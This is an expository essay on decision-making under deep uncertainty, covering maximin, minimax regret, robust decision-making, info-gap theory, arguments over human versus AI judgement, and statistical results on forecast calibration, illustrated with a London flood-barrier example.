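
A Bayesian could make any of these choices too. Someone who gives the three states probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% will pick C, and someone who gives them 10%, 20% and 70% will pick B. Maximin and minimax regret differ in that they use only the payoffs and no evidence about the sea.

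### An option nobody chooses

Now add option D, which is to do almost nothing. It pays 15 if the sea hardly rises and 0 otherwise.

| Option | Regret, small rise | Regret, moderate rise | Regret, large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Minimax regret now picks A. Adding D reverses the ranking of A and C, even though neither has changed and the rule does not pick D. For a small rise, D increases the best payoff from 12 to 15, which adds 3 to the regret of every other option in that state. C's regret is now largest in that state, but A's is still largest in another. Decision theorists call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives.

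The rule is open to manipulation, because a consultant who wants A could get it chosen by proposing D, knowing that nobody will choose D. A defender of the rule can fairly say that D is relevant to regret, since planners who turn it down give up a chance at 15, but this does not prevent the manipulation.

### Conditions that no rule can meet together

The other rules have comparable faults. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, listed conditions a reasonable rule might meet and worked out which rules meet each one. Under three of these conditions, a rule's ranking of the original options should not change when a new option is added, when every option gets the same bonus in one state, or when one state is split into several with identical payoffs. The London table is enough to show that each rule violates one of these three conditions.

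| Rule | Change to the problem | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | London gets 5 in compensation after a large rise, whatever it built | B | C |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha = 0.2$ | the same compensation | B | C |
| Minimax regret | D becomes available | C | A |
| Equal weighting | "large rise" becomes three states with the same payoffs | A | B |

The last row can be checked by averaging over five states instead of three, which gives 3.4 for A, 4 for B and 3.6 for C. Planners could cause this reversal merely by dividing "more than a metre" into three bands.

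Milnor's paper, as published in 1954, shows that no rule meets all his conditions. Only equal weighting ranks all options without cycles, ignores the names of the states, prefers whatever is better in every state, and keeps its ranking of existing options when a new option is added or when every option gets the same bonus in one state. But splitting one state into two can change that ranking, which violates another of his conditions.

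In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) proves a similar impossibility result without the condition about bonuses. His proof uses a stricter form of dominance, under which an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better should rank above it. The proof runs as follows with payoffs of 12 and 0.

1. Compare (12, 0, 0) with (0, 12, 12). Neither option distinguishes the second state from the third. If splitting a state makes no difference, this is the same comparison as (12, 0) with (0, 12). Those two differ only in which state has which name, so they rank equally.
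2. Compare (0, 12, 12) with (12, 12, 0). These also differ only in the order of the states, so they rank equally.
3. It follows that (12, 0, 0) ranks equally with (12, 12, 0), although the second option pays 12 more in one state and never pays less.

Step 3 also requires that rankings be transitive and that adding a third option never change the ranking of two others. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule is sensitive to how people divide up the states, so critics should stop treating this problem as a special defect of equal weighting. He does not offer a definitive way to divide them, and he suspects that the most natural proposal would vastly increase the number of states.

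Dropping the stricter dominance condition avoids the problem but has a serious drawback. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs Hurwicz's theorem that anyone who keeps the other conditions and a weaker form of dominance must be indifferent between any two options with the same best and worst payoffs. By the steps above, if (12, 0, 0) and (12, 12, 0) rank equally, then A, at (12, 5, 0), lies between them and must rank equally with both, so the 5 makes no difference. A reader's comment below the article draws the natural conclusion that someone who refuses to give the states probabilities has no principled way of deciding how much the middle cases should matter.

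Some of these conditions are more compelling than others. Compensation after a large rise would remove the danger that a follower of maximin was guarding against, so a change of mind there seems reasonable. A choice that depends on how many bands somebody drew on a chart is much harder to excuse. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) favour equal weighting, on the grounds that the condition about added options is particularly important for the course's subject. Somebody who cares more about the splitting of states would reject equal weighting first. The choice between rules therefore depends on which conditions matter most, a question that may be clearer but is no closer to being settled.

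### When the worst case should decide

Governments face the same choice when they regulate new technologies or plan for disasters. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that American regulators must justify every significant rule by its costs and benefits, but decision scientists have not agreed on a method for catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify. Maximin is a tempting substitute, and *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines when regulators can defend using it.

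The philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for gains above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. An example from Stephen Gardiner fits these conditions well. One option pays the chooser $100 or gets them shot, and the other pays $50 or gets them a slap on the wrist. A chooser who has no idea of the chances should take the second.

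Gardiner thinks that climate change also meets the conditions, since the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. Sunstein doubts that it meets the condition about not caring for gains. A country that followed maximin on climate would spend enormous sums at once, and higher energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty. He makes the same point about artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Precautions that cost almost nothing, however, can be recommended without a theory.

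Following maximin can therefore mean giving up large gains to avoid small or remote harms. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, with no probabilities for either, and maximin would require banning it. Before applying the rule, he asks regulators to consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would give up by avoiding it. They can often judge both roughly without probabilities. In the London example, choosing B over A raises the worst payoff from 0 to 4 but gives up 8 if the sea hardly rises. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 0 represents, which could be a scheme that merely failed to pay for itself or a flooded Underground.

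Some economists object that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases of pure uncertainty, because "risk" presupposes probabilities that nobody has in those cases. He accepts that the objection can hold when people know a range of probabilities. If a terrible outcome has a chance of between 0.02% and 0.05%, regulators who follow maximin consider only the outcome and ignore the range they know.

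Sunstein's argument from budgets is harder to answer. A society might face ten or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as many lesser disasters with known chances of up to 90%. Under maximin, it must spend heavily on each catastrophe, and the first may use up the money for everything else. Sunstein's earlier *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but names four conditions in which it is attractive, including Knightian uncertainty. In the later article, he still finds strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

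Maximin can also make evidence useless. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) analyses decisions such as whether to adopt a policy when no amount of data could pin down its effect completely. In a general class of these problems, ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin, so a better forecasting system would not help someone who follows that rule. Minimax regret instead allows infinitely many optimal rules when the gap in knowledge is severe enough, and all of them sometimes leave the recommendation to chance.

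### Improving the plan instead of ranking it

The rules so far choose among fixed options, but engineers often respond to uncertainty by designing better options. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies that people in different fields use to do this, including layered defences, contingency plans and cheap parts that break to protect expensive ones. Many don't require a precise forecast of what will go wrong.

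Robust decision-making, a method that researchers associated with RAND developed, turns this into a procedure. Conventional analysis first predicts the future and then looks for the best response to it. Robust decision-making starts from a plan and looks for the futures that would defeat it:

1. The analysts take a proposed strategy, often the one that the agency already prefers, and agree with the agency on what would count as failure.
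2. They simulate the strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. A statistical search through the results picks out the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. Practitioners call this scenario discovery.
4. The planners revise the strategy to cope with those conditions, often by adding a step that they will take only if a warning sign appears.
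5. They run the new version through the same futures and compare what it costs with what it saves.

In a well-known case, analysts from RAND applied the method to a study of the Colorado River's water supply up to 2060, which the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river finished in 2012. The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six demand scenarios and two sets of reservoir operating rules, which made 23,508 futures. One sign of failure was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level.

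The analysts found from the search that existing management tended to fail on this measure when the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged less than 13 million over some eight-year dry spell. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical average is itself about 15 million, so the system was vulnerable to conditions close to those it had already experienced. The analysts then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, water reuse and desalination, in the same futures. The packages made failure less common but did not eliminate it. Conservation by cities and farms was useful in a wide range of futures, while the region could delay some costlier projects until it could tell from the river's flow whether it needed them.

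The analysis identified which dry futures mattered without anyone having to agree on the probability of a dry future. But the share of simulations in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail. Of the 1,959 flow sequences, 1,744 drew on tree-ring records of past droughts and only 112 came from climate models. Counting failures across the whole set gives the climate models a weight of about 6%, only because of how many runs were available. Equal weighting of states has the same problem, because the result depends on how the states are divided. The simulations also leave out any kind of failure that nobody built into the model.

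The method does not remove the need for a criterion either. Its practitioners have called a plan "robust" if it gives up a little of its best performance to be less sensitive to wrong assumptions, if it does well compared with its rivals in most futures, or if it keeps options open. These definitions can favour different plans, but the procedure can reduce the disagreement. Suppose London's engineers see A fail in a large rise and add a cheap emergency measure, creating a new option with payoffs of (10, 5, 3). Its largest regret is 2 and its average payoff is 6, so it beats A, B and C under both minimax regret and equal weighting. Maximin still favours B, but by a margin of 1 instead of 3.

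### How wrong a guess can be

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, asks how far a best guess can be from the truth before a plan stops being good enough. The planners give a best estimate $\tilde{u}$ of the unknown quantity and a lowest acceptable result $r$. The robustness of an option $f$ is the largest error $h$ that still leaves every result acceptable:

$$\hat{h}(f) = \max\{\,h : R(f,u) \ge r \text{ for every } u \text{ within } h \text{ of } \tilde{u}\,\}$$

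Here $R(f,u)$ is the result of the option when the quantity turns out to be $u$. The theory recommends the option with the greatest robustness. It needs no probabilities and no limit on how large the error might be.

Suppose the best guess for London is a rise of 0.6 metres. Design X gives an acceptable result for any rise from 0.2 to 1.0 metres. Design Y does so from 0.5 to 2.0 metres, because it wastes money if the rise is smaller. X remains acceptable if the guess is wrong by up to 0.4 metres in either direction, and Y only if it is wrong by up to 0.1, so X is the better choice under info-gap theory.

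Moshe Sniedovich, its most persistent critic, calls the approach a "voodoo decision theory". He objects that it searches outwards from a guess and stops at the first failure, although under severe uncertainty the guess may be far wrong. In the example, planners may think anything from 0 to 2 metres is possible. Y is acceptable over three quarters of that range and X over two fifths, but the calculation for Y stops at 0.5 metres and never reaches the long stretch where Y works. If the guess had been 1.2 metres, X would have failed at the guess itself and Y would have tolerated an error of 0.7 metres. Sniedovich also showed that the formula is mathematically a form of maximin, applied only near the estimate instead of to everything that could happen.

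Ben-Haim replies that info-gap theory is not a worst-case analysis. It looks for a result that is good enough, and when nobody can put a limit on the uncertainty, every option's worst case may be unboundedly bad. Defenders add that the estimate is the best one available, so it is useful to know how large an error a plan can survive. Both points are sound, but they support using info-gap theory only to test how sensitive a plan is to errors in an estimate that people have some reason to trust. They do not answer Sniedovich's objection when the estimate is little better than a guess, which is when supporters most often recommend the theory.

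### Two deciders with the same forecasts

Without an agreed decision rule, people can disagree about which AI system makes more reliable decisions. Suppose two systems forecast the same nine payoffs for London and the same wide ranges of probability for the three states, so that no test of their forecasts could distinguish them. The first system follows maximin and recommends B, while the second follows minimax regret and recommends C. An official who judges advice by its worst possible outcome will call the first system more reliable, and an official who judges it by the largest missed opportunity will prefer the second.

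A single outcome cannot settle whether B or C was the better choice, because it shows only which state occurred. C does better than B by 5 if the rise is small and by 2 if it is moderate, but worse by 3 if the rise is large. A long record of similar decisions would help more. If the three states came up equally often, C would average 5.33 against B's 4. If large rises made up 70% of cases and small ones 10%, C would average 2.8, less than B's 4. But comparing averages already assumes a criterion, and a city that could not recover from a single payoff of 1 has good reason to reject it.

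The second system would also change its recommendation to A if somebody added D to the list, even though it had no new information about the sea. Two testers could therefore report different advice from the same system if only one of them included D. Similarly, a committee of human planners might choose B and a system C even if both had the same information about the Thames.

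## Arguments for and against a human advantage under deep uncertainty

A committee and a machine with the same forecasts may choose different flood defences because they follow different decision rules. Many scholars think there is a more basic difference, that people judge better than machines when nobody knows the probabilities or can list the outcomes. Others think machines judge better. Both sides argue largely from how people and machines work. Some of their claims apply to every possible machine, some only to systems that learn from past data, and some only to the systems that existed when the claim was made.

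### Theories that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that human thinking is a kind of theorising. A person forms a belief about what might be possible, works out what would have to be true for it to happen, and runs experiments to find out, so the evidence often comes last. They call the gap between a belief and the existing evidence a data-belief asymmetry. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on these gaps, although psychologists usually treat them as faults, such as wishful thinking.

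Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in public, the *New York Times* predicted that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. They had also studied birds, but focused on how the wings moved in a turn rather than on weight. They divided flight into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering) and built a wind tunnel to work on lift. Their measurements showed that earlier lift figures from the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal were too high.

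Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633 that has read everything published up to that date. They think it would reject Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun, because most of the writers it had read did. They also think it could not tell that the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer, was nonsense.

This comparison is uneven because it sets Galileo against an average of everyone's writing. Most educated people in 1633 would also have rejected his view. Galileo also had a telescope, while the imagined model had only text. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of flight with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. Their account may explain where new ideas come from, but it doesn't help a planner identify which unconventional inventors will succeed.

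The Wrights also probably did not have to believe more than the evidence supported. Suppose an experiment costs 1 unit, success would be worth 100, and the evidence gives success a 2% chance. The expected gain is 2, twice the cost, so a strict Bayesian would build the wind tunnel while still thinking that flight would probably fail. Felin and Holweg could reply that hardly anyone risks their savings and their life on a 2% chance, so people need conviction to keep going. That may well be true of human motivation, but a machine could run the same experiments without conviction.

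The scope of Felin and Holweg's claim is not entirely clear. They write of "structural limits" on AI, but a footnote restricts their argument to past and current systems and allows that future ones might reason as people do. The journal *Strategy Science* accepted their paper in September 2024, so "current" means the models of that time. They believed that these models repeated the language of reasoning from their training data without actually reasoning. Their evidence included studies in which slightly rewording a familiar puzzle made models perform much worse than people. They also cited ARC, François Chollet's test of how well a solver handles unfamiliar puzzles.

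Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, write that language models had failed at ARC "until recently", and they cite Chollet's own 2024 report of a breakthrough score by OpenAI's o3. Developers may have prepared their systems for this kind of task in the meantime, but the result still makes it hard to maintain that language models can solve only problems they have already seen.

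Felin and Holweg also argue that formulating a problem takes more intelligence than solving one. ARC cannot test this because its puzzles are already formulated. In earlier AI successes, such as predicting the structure of proteins, they argue that human scientists supplied the hypotheses. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites more recent AI systems that discover physical laws and generate new hypotheses. Whether Felin and Holweg's argument still holds depends on how much of the question people supply in each case, and that share is changing quickly.

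### Futures nobody can compute

In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue that Knightian uncertainty confronts entrepreneurs with four linked problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. They conclude that these problems limit the use of AI because parts of them are computationally irreducible. A process is computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its result faster than the process itself.

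Competition can make the future hard to predict. Suppose two ferry companies each choose between a northern and a southern route. The larger company wants to be on the same route as its rival, and the rival wants to avoid it. If the larger company forecasts its rival's choice and the rival can work out this forecast, the rival will take the other route and the forecast will be wrong.

This limit would apply to people as well as to every machine, however advanced. A human forecaster at the larger company would fail in the same way, unless the brain can do something that no computation can. People do have one advantage, because a rival can buy the same forecasting system but not a copy of the manager's private judgement. Felin and Holweg make the related point that if every firm uses the same prediction machines, firms will tend to reach the same conclusions. But a firm could also make itself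 hard to copy by building its own system or choosing its route at random, so this advantage does not depend on a human making the choice.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King confine machines to what Savage called small worlds, where it is always possible to consider the outcomes before acting. They doubt that anyone can put probabilities on real novelty. In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, they write, "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." But people could not have forecast the wheel either. A person or a machine could have given some probability to an unspecified improvement in transport, as Karni and Vierø's theory of incomplete lists of possible outcomes allows. Kay and King's example favours people only if machines cannot invent things, which is a separate claim that needs evidence about particular machines.

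Smith (2016), in *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that human decision-making has proved "relatively robust" under radical uncertainty, while decisions that rely only on fixed rules or probabilistic models are bound to be brittle. One of his reasons is that AI systems assume a complete list of possible futures and then search it. This describes a chess program well but a language model poorly. If planners ask a language model what could go wrong with a new barrier, it can suggest a cyberattack on the gates even though nobody listed that possibility for it. Smith was judging the systems of his time, and wrote that AI was not "as yet" any nearer to solving the problem without human help. Systems that don't need a complete list may still be brittle for other reasons.

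### What machine learning leaves out

Lehman and colleagues offer such a reason, tracing brittleness to the mathematics that researchers use to define what a system should learn. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They want systems to be robust to Knightian uncertainty, by which they mean able to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in new situations that nobody could foresee. They argue that the standard mathematics leaves out this robustness in several ways.

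1. It assumes that the world in which people use the system is the same as the one in which it trained, and that neither changes.
2. It gives less weight to rewards the later they come. The system maximises $G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where $R_1$ is the first reward, $R_2$ the second and so on, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a loss of a million points a thousand steps ahead counts as a loss of only about 43 points now.
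3. It divides experience into separate episodes. A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly faster pays almost nothing within one episode, and the damage that builds up over many episodes never enters its score.
4. It usually scores the average result and ignores the spread. One taxi that takes 40 minutes give or take 5 scores the same as another that takes 40 give or take 20.
5. It trains one copy of a system, although companies may release thousands. If hundreds of self-driving cars share the same weakness, one rare kind of weather can defeat them all on the same day.

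Researchers know about these assumptions and have found ways to relax each of them. Lehman and colleagues object that somebody must then specify how the world might vary, which leaves the experimenter to anticipate the unknown. They call this approach "anticipate-and-train", in which people collect the problems they can think of, train a system on them, and hope it will cope with the rest. In their example, a system has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. When it meets a new kind whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones, it generalises from what it knows and eats the mushroom. A sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone because it is new.

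Evolution follows a different strategy, which Lehman and colleagues call "diversify-and-filter". Living things vary constantly, and conditions eliminate the unsuccessful variants, with no fixed date at which the test ends. Each species also changes the conditions for others, so unexpected challenges keep arising. And evolution can alter any part of an organism, including the way it learns. Lehman and colleagues argue that these four features together produce robustness without anyone having to define it. In the late 1980s, for example, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there, although their ancestors had never encountered those conditions.

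But the zebra mussel is an example only because it survived. A species that died in the ballast tanks, or soon after arriving, would not have become one. Even trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years, eventually died out. Life is robust mainly as a whole, because it can continue after losing a great many species. London cannot copy this strategy, because it has one estuary and cannot build a hundred barriers to see which survive.

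The argument supports human judgement only indirectly, in that people are a product of evolution. Lehman and colleagues point out that American drivers can manage on British roads, while in early 2025 it seemed exceedingly ambitious to expect this of a self-driving system trained only in the United States. Evolution gave people a fear of predators and a reluctance to eat strange things, which help protect them from unfamiliar dangers, but it is much less clear that it prepared them to judge how fast an ice sheet will melt.

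Lehman and colleagues write that nothing in principle prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter, and they suggest ways to begin, such as training many different solutions and discarding those that fail on unusual cases. They also grant that huge training sets have let language models handle far more than the standard mathematics would suggest. They saw language models' poor record on ARC as a sign of the blind spot, but o3's breakthrough weakens that evidence. Their point about identical copies doesn't depend on test scores, because copies of a better system may fail less often but will still tend to fail together.

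### No free lunch

Several of these arguments assume that one kind of learner handles unfamiliar cases better than another. A "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 shows that this cannot be true in general. All learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every way the world might be, with each way counted equally.

A small example shows why. Suppose each winter on the Thames is either calm (C) or brings a storm surge (S), and two forecasters see two winters and have to predict the third. Stay always predicts that it will be like the second, and Switch always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible histories of the three winters.

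| First two winters | Possible histories | Stay is right in | Switch is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm, calm | CCC, CCS | CCC | CCS |
| calm, surge | CSC, CSS | CSS | CSC |
| surge, calm | SCC, SCS | SCC | SCS |
| surge, surge | SSC, SSS | SSS | SSC |

Each forecaster is right in four of the eight histories. A cleverer method would do no better, because two histories remain possible after any first two winters, and any prediction fits exactly one of them. This holds whether the prediction comes from a neural network or from an engineer with forty years' experience of the river.

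Now suppose that winters tend to come in runs, so that the third is like the second 80% of the time. Stay will be right in 80% of cases and Switch in 20%. Stay does better only because its assumption happens to fit the river. If the climate changes so that surges alternate with calm winters, the same assumption will make Stay less accurate than Switch. Using past winters to choose between the assumptions requires a further assumption, that future winters will resemble past ones.

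The theorem counts every history equally, including the great majority in which there is no pattern to learn. The real world has plenty of patterns, so the theorem doesn't imply that all forecasters are equally good in practice. It does rule out the claim that people, or machines, are better at handling novelty whatever form it takes. Anyone who claims an advantage therefore has to say which assumptions produce it and why they should fit the case at hand.

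According to Felin and Holweg, a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the largest language models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), more than 350,000 times as much. They see the child's success as a sign that people build theories from very little data, an ability planners would value when records are short. The theorem suggests that the child must also start with assumptions that suit human language. That fit is not surprising, since people created language and passed it on to children. Nobody shaped the sea or the financial system to suit human learners, so this ability may help much less there.

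### What machines have in their favour

Felin and Holweg quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Kahneman also said it was hard to imagine that, "with sufficient data", anything would remain that only people could do. Planners facing deep uncertainty lack sufficient data, so the case for machines needs other grounds. Csaszar and colleagues offer three: machines draw on more information, judge more consistently, and can consider more possibilities at once.

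The argument from information is that a person knows a few similar cases from experience, while a language model has learned from millions of documents about technology, business and culture. A planner in London may know two or three other estuaries well. A model can draw on accounts of flood defences worldwide, one of which may resemble London's problem in a way the planner would miss. However, a model can also learn its sources' errors. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that prevailing narratives can distort a model's judgement, which is the valid point in Felin and Holweg's story about 1633.

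Consistency helps because people often give different answers to the same question on different days. Psychologists call this variation noise. If someone makes many estimates, the average squared error is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where bias is how far the estimates are wrong on average and noise is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they scatter. Suppose an engineer's estimates of sea-level rise are right on average but scatter with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Her average squared error is 100. A machine that is always 6 centimetres too low has an error of only 36, so it does better although it is never right. Consistency is one of the standard explanations for the success of simple statistical rules against experts, which Paul Meehl documented in 1954.

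But groups of people can reduce noise too. If nine such engineers make independent estimates and average them, their error falls to 100/9, or about 11, which is lower than the machine's. Averaging nine estimates from the machine does not help, because each one is 6 centimetres too low. Real engineers read the same reports and share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Csaszar and colleagues describe choosing a model over people as a shift from the varied errors of individuals to the systematic error of the model. Systematic error is a particular problem when nobody can check the answers, because agreement between repeated runs looks like confirmation.

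Supporters of AI argue that a machine can weigh thousands of features at once and does not get tired. It could also watch for early warning signs, propose new designs and test each of them in many scenarios, leaving the final choice to people. RAND's analysts needed computers to examine thousands of possible futures for the Colorado River. The assumptions that go into a machine's search limit what it can find, though a language model may suggest some that the analysts had missed.

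There is now some evidence that these strengths matter in practice. In a draft from February 2026, Csaszar and colleagues report that the best language model ranked 79% of pairs of live Kickstarter projects correctly, compared with 67% for the best of three trained investors. This counts against Felin and Holweg's view that AI cannot assist decisions under uncertainty, but it does not test their claim about originating ideas, because the model did not come up with any of the projects. The projects' outcomes also depended on how people would react to a sales pitch, which a model trained on human writing should be good at predicting, and they were known within weeks.

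Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warns that more processing capacity helps less than it seems to. Each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations to consider, so thirty factors produce more than a billion. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more factors in the same time. Deep uncertainty also limits accuracy, because calculation cannot supply information that nobody has. Both limits apply to people and to all machines. Pilditch found no evidence in early 2024 that AI reasoned better than people under uncertainty, but considered improvement on the human standard "eminently feasible". The Kickstarter result is a first piece of such evidence, although for a much easier kind of problem than the ones that worried him.

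His main concern is that organisations turn to AI most eagerly for the hardest problems, where errors are also hardest to see. If nobody notices the errors, trust grows, oversight weakens and more organisations adopt the same tools. If London follows an AI system's advice on its barrier in 2040, it may take decades to find out whether the advice was good. Other coastal cities could adopt the same system long before then, and a mistake in its assumptions about the sea would affect all their defences at once.

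## What statistics proves about a system judging its own accuracy

A city that must wait decades to learn whether a system's advice was good has a strong reason to ask the system how reliable it is. Statisticians have proved a good deal about how far such a self-assessment can be trusted. Much depends on whether anyone has compared the system's earlier answers with labels, and on how closely new cases resemble old ones.

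### Certain of being calibrated

Suppose a forecaster states a chance of rain every evening, learns the next day whether it rained, and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule. She can hold any opinions about the weather that obey the laws of probability. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that, before her first forecast, she will assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. She will be just as certain of being calibrated on any infinite series of days that she can pick out before knowing their weather, such as Sundays or days after snow.

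Her forecast is her expected value for the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), given everything she has learned. She therefore expects each error to be zero on average, whatever errors came before it, and such errors tend to cancel out. By her own probabilities, the average error over $n$ days has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$. Over 10,000 days, that is a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, so she considers an average error of five points practically impossible.

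Dawid gives an example in which the gap appears anyway. Each day, a forecaster names a temperature for Denver that she thinks the day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Suppose the maximum turns out to be higher on 80% of days. Anyone else would conclude that she guesses too low and should aim higher. But her forecast for tomorrow already takes account of her whole record, so correcting it further would give the same event two different probabilities. Dawid concluded that recalibrating in this way is incoherent, although it looks sensible. The result made him less confident that coherence is the right standard everywhere.

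Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, was less troubled. He pointed out, as Binmore did with his roulette player, that coherent beliefs need not be accurate. He also doubted that anyone could write down the probabilities in the theorem. Like those in Savage's theory, they would have to allow in advance for everything the forecaster might learn.

Dawid thought the dilemma harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users trust it only provisionally and change or discard it when its predictions go wrong. That seems right, and it applies to AI systems too, but it means that the users' doubts have to come from outside the system's own probabilities. A coherent system would be equally certain of its calibration whether its starting assumptions were excellent or absurd, so its certainty is no evidence of their quality. The theorem also assumes that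 each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, which is impossible for London's forecasts for 2120.

### Weather that spoils any record

Dawid left open whether any set of probabilities could justify this certainty by being calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none could. If it rains with probability 80% whenever the forecaster gives less than 50%, and 20% whenever she gives 50% or more, no number she states will match the frequency of rain on the days when she states it. Forecasts don't affect real weather, but a competitor might respond to them, like the ferry company that takes whichever route its rival does not expect.

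Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, asked how common such sequences are. He imagined two players who take turns adding days to an endless record of snowy and snowless weather, each adding as many as they like. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, tries to prevent it. On her turn, the spoiler makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and continues until the average error on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days is at least 0.25. She can do this on every turn, so the forecaster never ends up calibrated, whatever the other player does. Because the spoiler has a winning strategy, the sequences on which the forecaster is miscalibrated count as "typical" in topology, and the rest count as rare.

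Belot concludes that Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical. This looks like arrogance, but failure can be typical in Belot's sense without being probable. By the same standard, the share of heads never settles down in a typical sequence of coin tosses, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero. So Belot's result gives a forecaster little reason to expect bad calibration, though it does show that the forecaster's certainty comes from her starting probabilities and not from the structure of the problem. A later article, *Pride and Probability*, addresses Belot's related charge about learning the truth. It finds that Bayesian learning typically succeeds for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it typically fails.

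### Calibrated without knowing anything

The spoiler wins because she knows each forecast before she chooses the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that the forecaster can win if she is allowed to randomize her forecasts. The spoiler can know the probability of each forecast, but she must choose the weather before seeing which one is drawn.

Forecast hedging is a simple example of such a rule. The forecaster uses only round numbers such as 40% and 50%. Suppose it has rained on three more of her 40% days than the forecast implies, and on one fewer of her 50% days. The squares of these imbalances add up to 3² + 1² = 10. The table gives the new sum after one more day, depending on her forecast and the weather.

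| Forecast | Sum if it rains | Sum if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.96 | 7.76 |
| 50% | 9.25 | 11.25 |
| 40% with chance 1/4, 50% with chance 3/4 (average) | 10.43 | 10.38 |

If she announced 40%, the spoiler would make it rain and the sum would jump by almost 4. If she picks at random with these odds, the sum grows by about 0.4 on average whether or not it rains, so the spoiler gains almost nothing by choosing the weather. The forecaster can always find either a forecast whose record is already exactly right or a neighbouring pair like this one, because it can't rain too rarely on days she gives 0% or too often on days she gives 100%. Over a long enough period, the imbalances become small compared with the number of days, except for a rounding error that finer steps reduce.

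The rule uses a list of past forecasts and outcomes but no meteorology, so a good calibration record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the events it forecasts. Forecaster A in the rain example, who always said 30%, had to know the climate. A forecaster who hedges doesn't need to know even that, and the guarantee still holds if the climate changes.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

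Stricter checks catch some forecasters that only appear skilled. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives an example in which the weather repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. A constant 50% forecast is calibrated over all days, and also over the odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. It fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But adding more checks of this kind does not solve the problem, because a forecaster that randomises can simultaneously pass every check that a computer program could carry out.

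Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and would pass anyone who knew the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities were. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the weather does. The result depends heavily on the requirement that the test pass informed forecasters under every possible set of true probabilities. A one-day test, for example, can hardly fail anyone, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens even when the forecaster knows the true probabilities.

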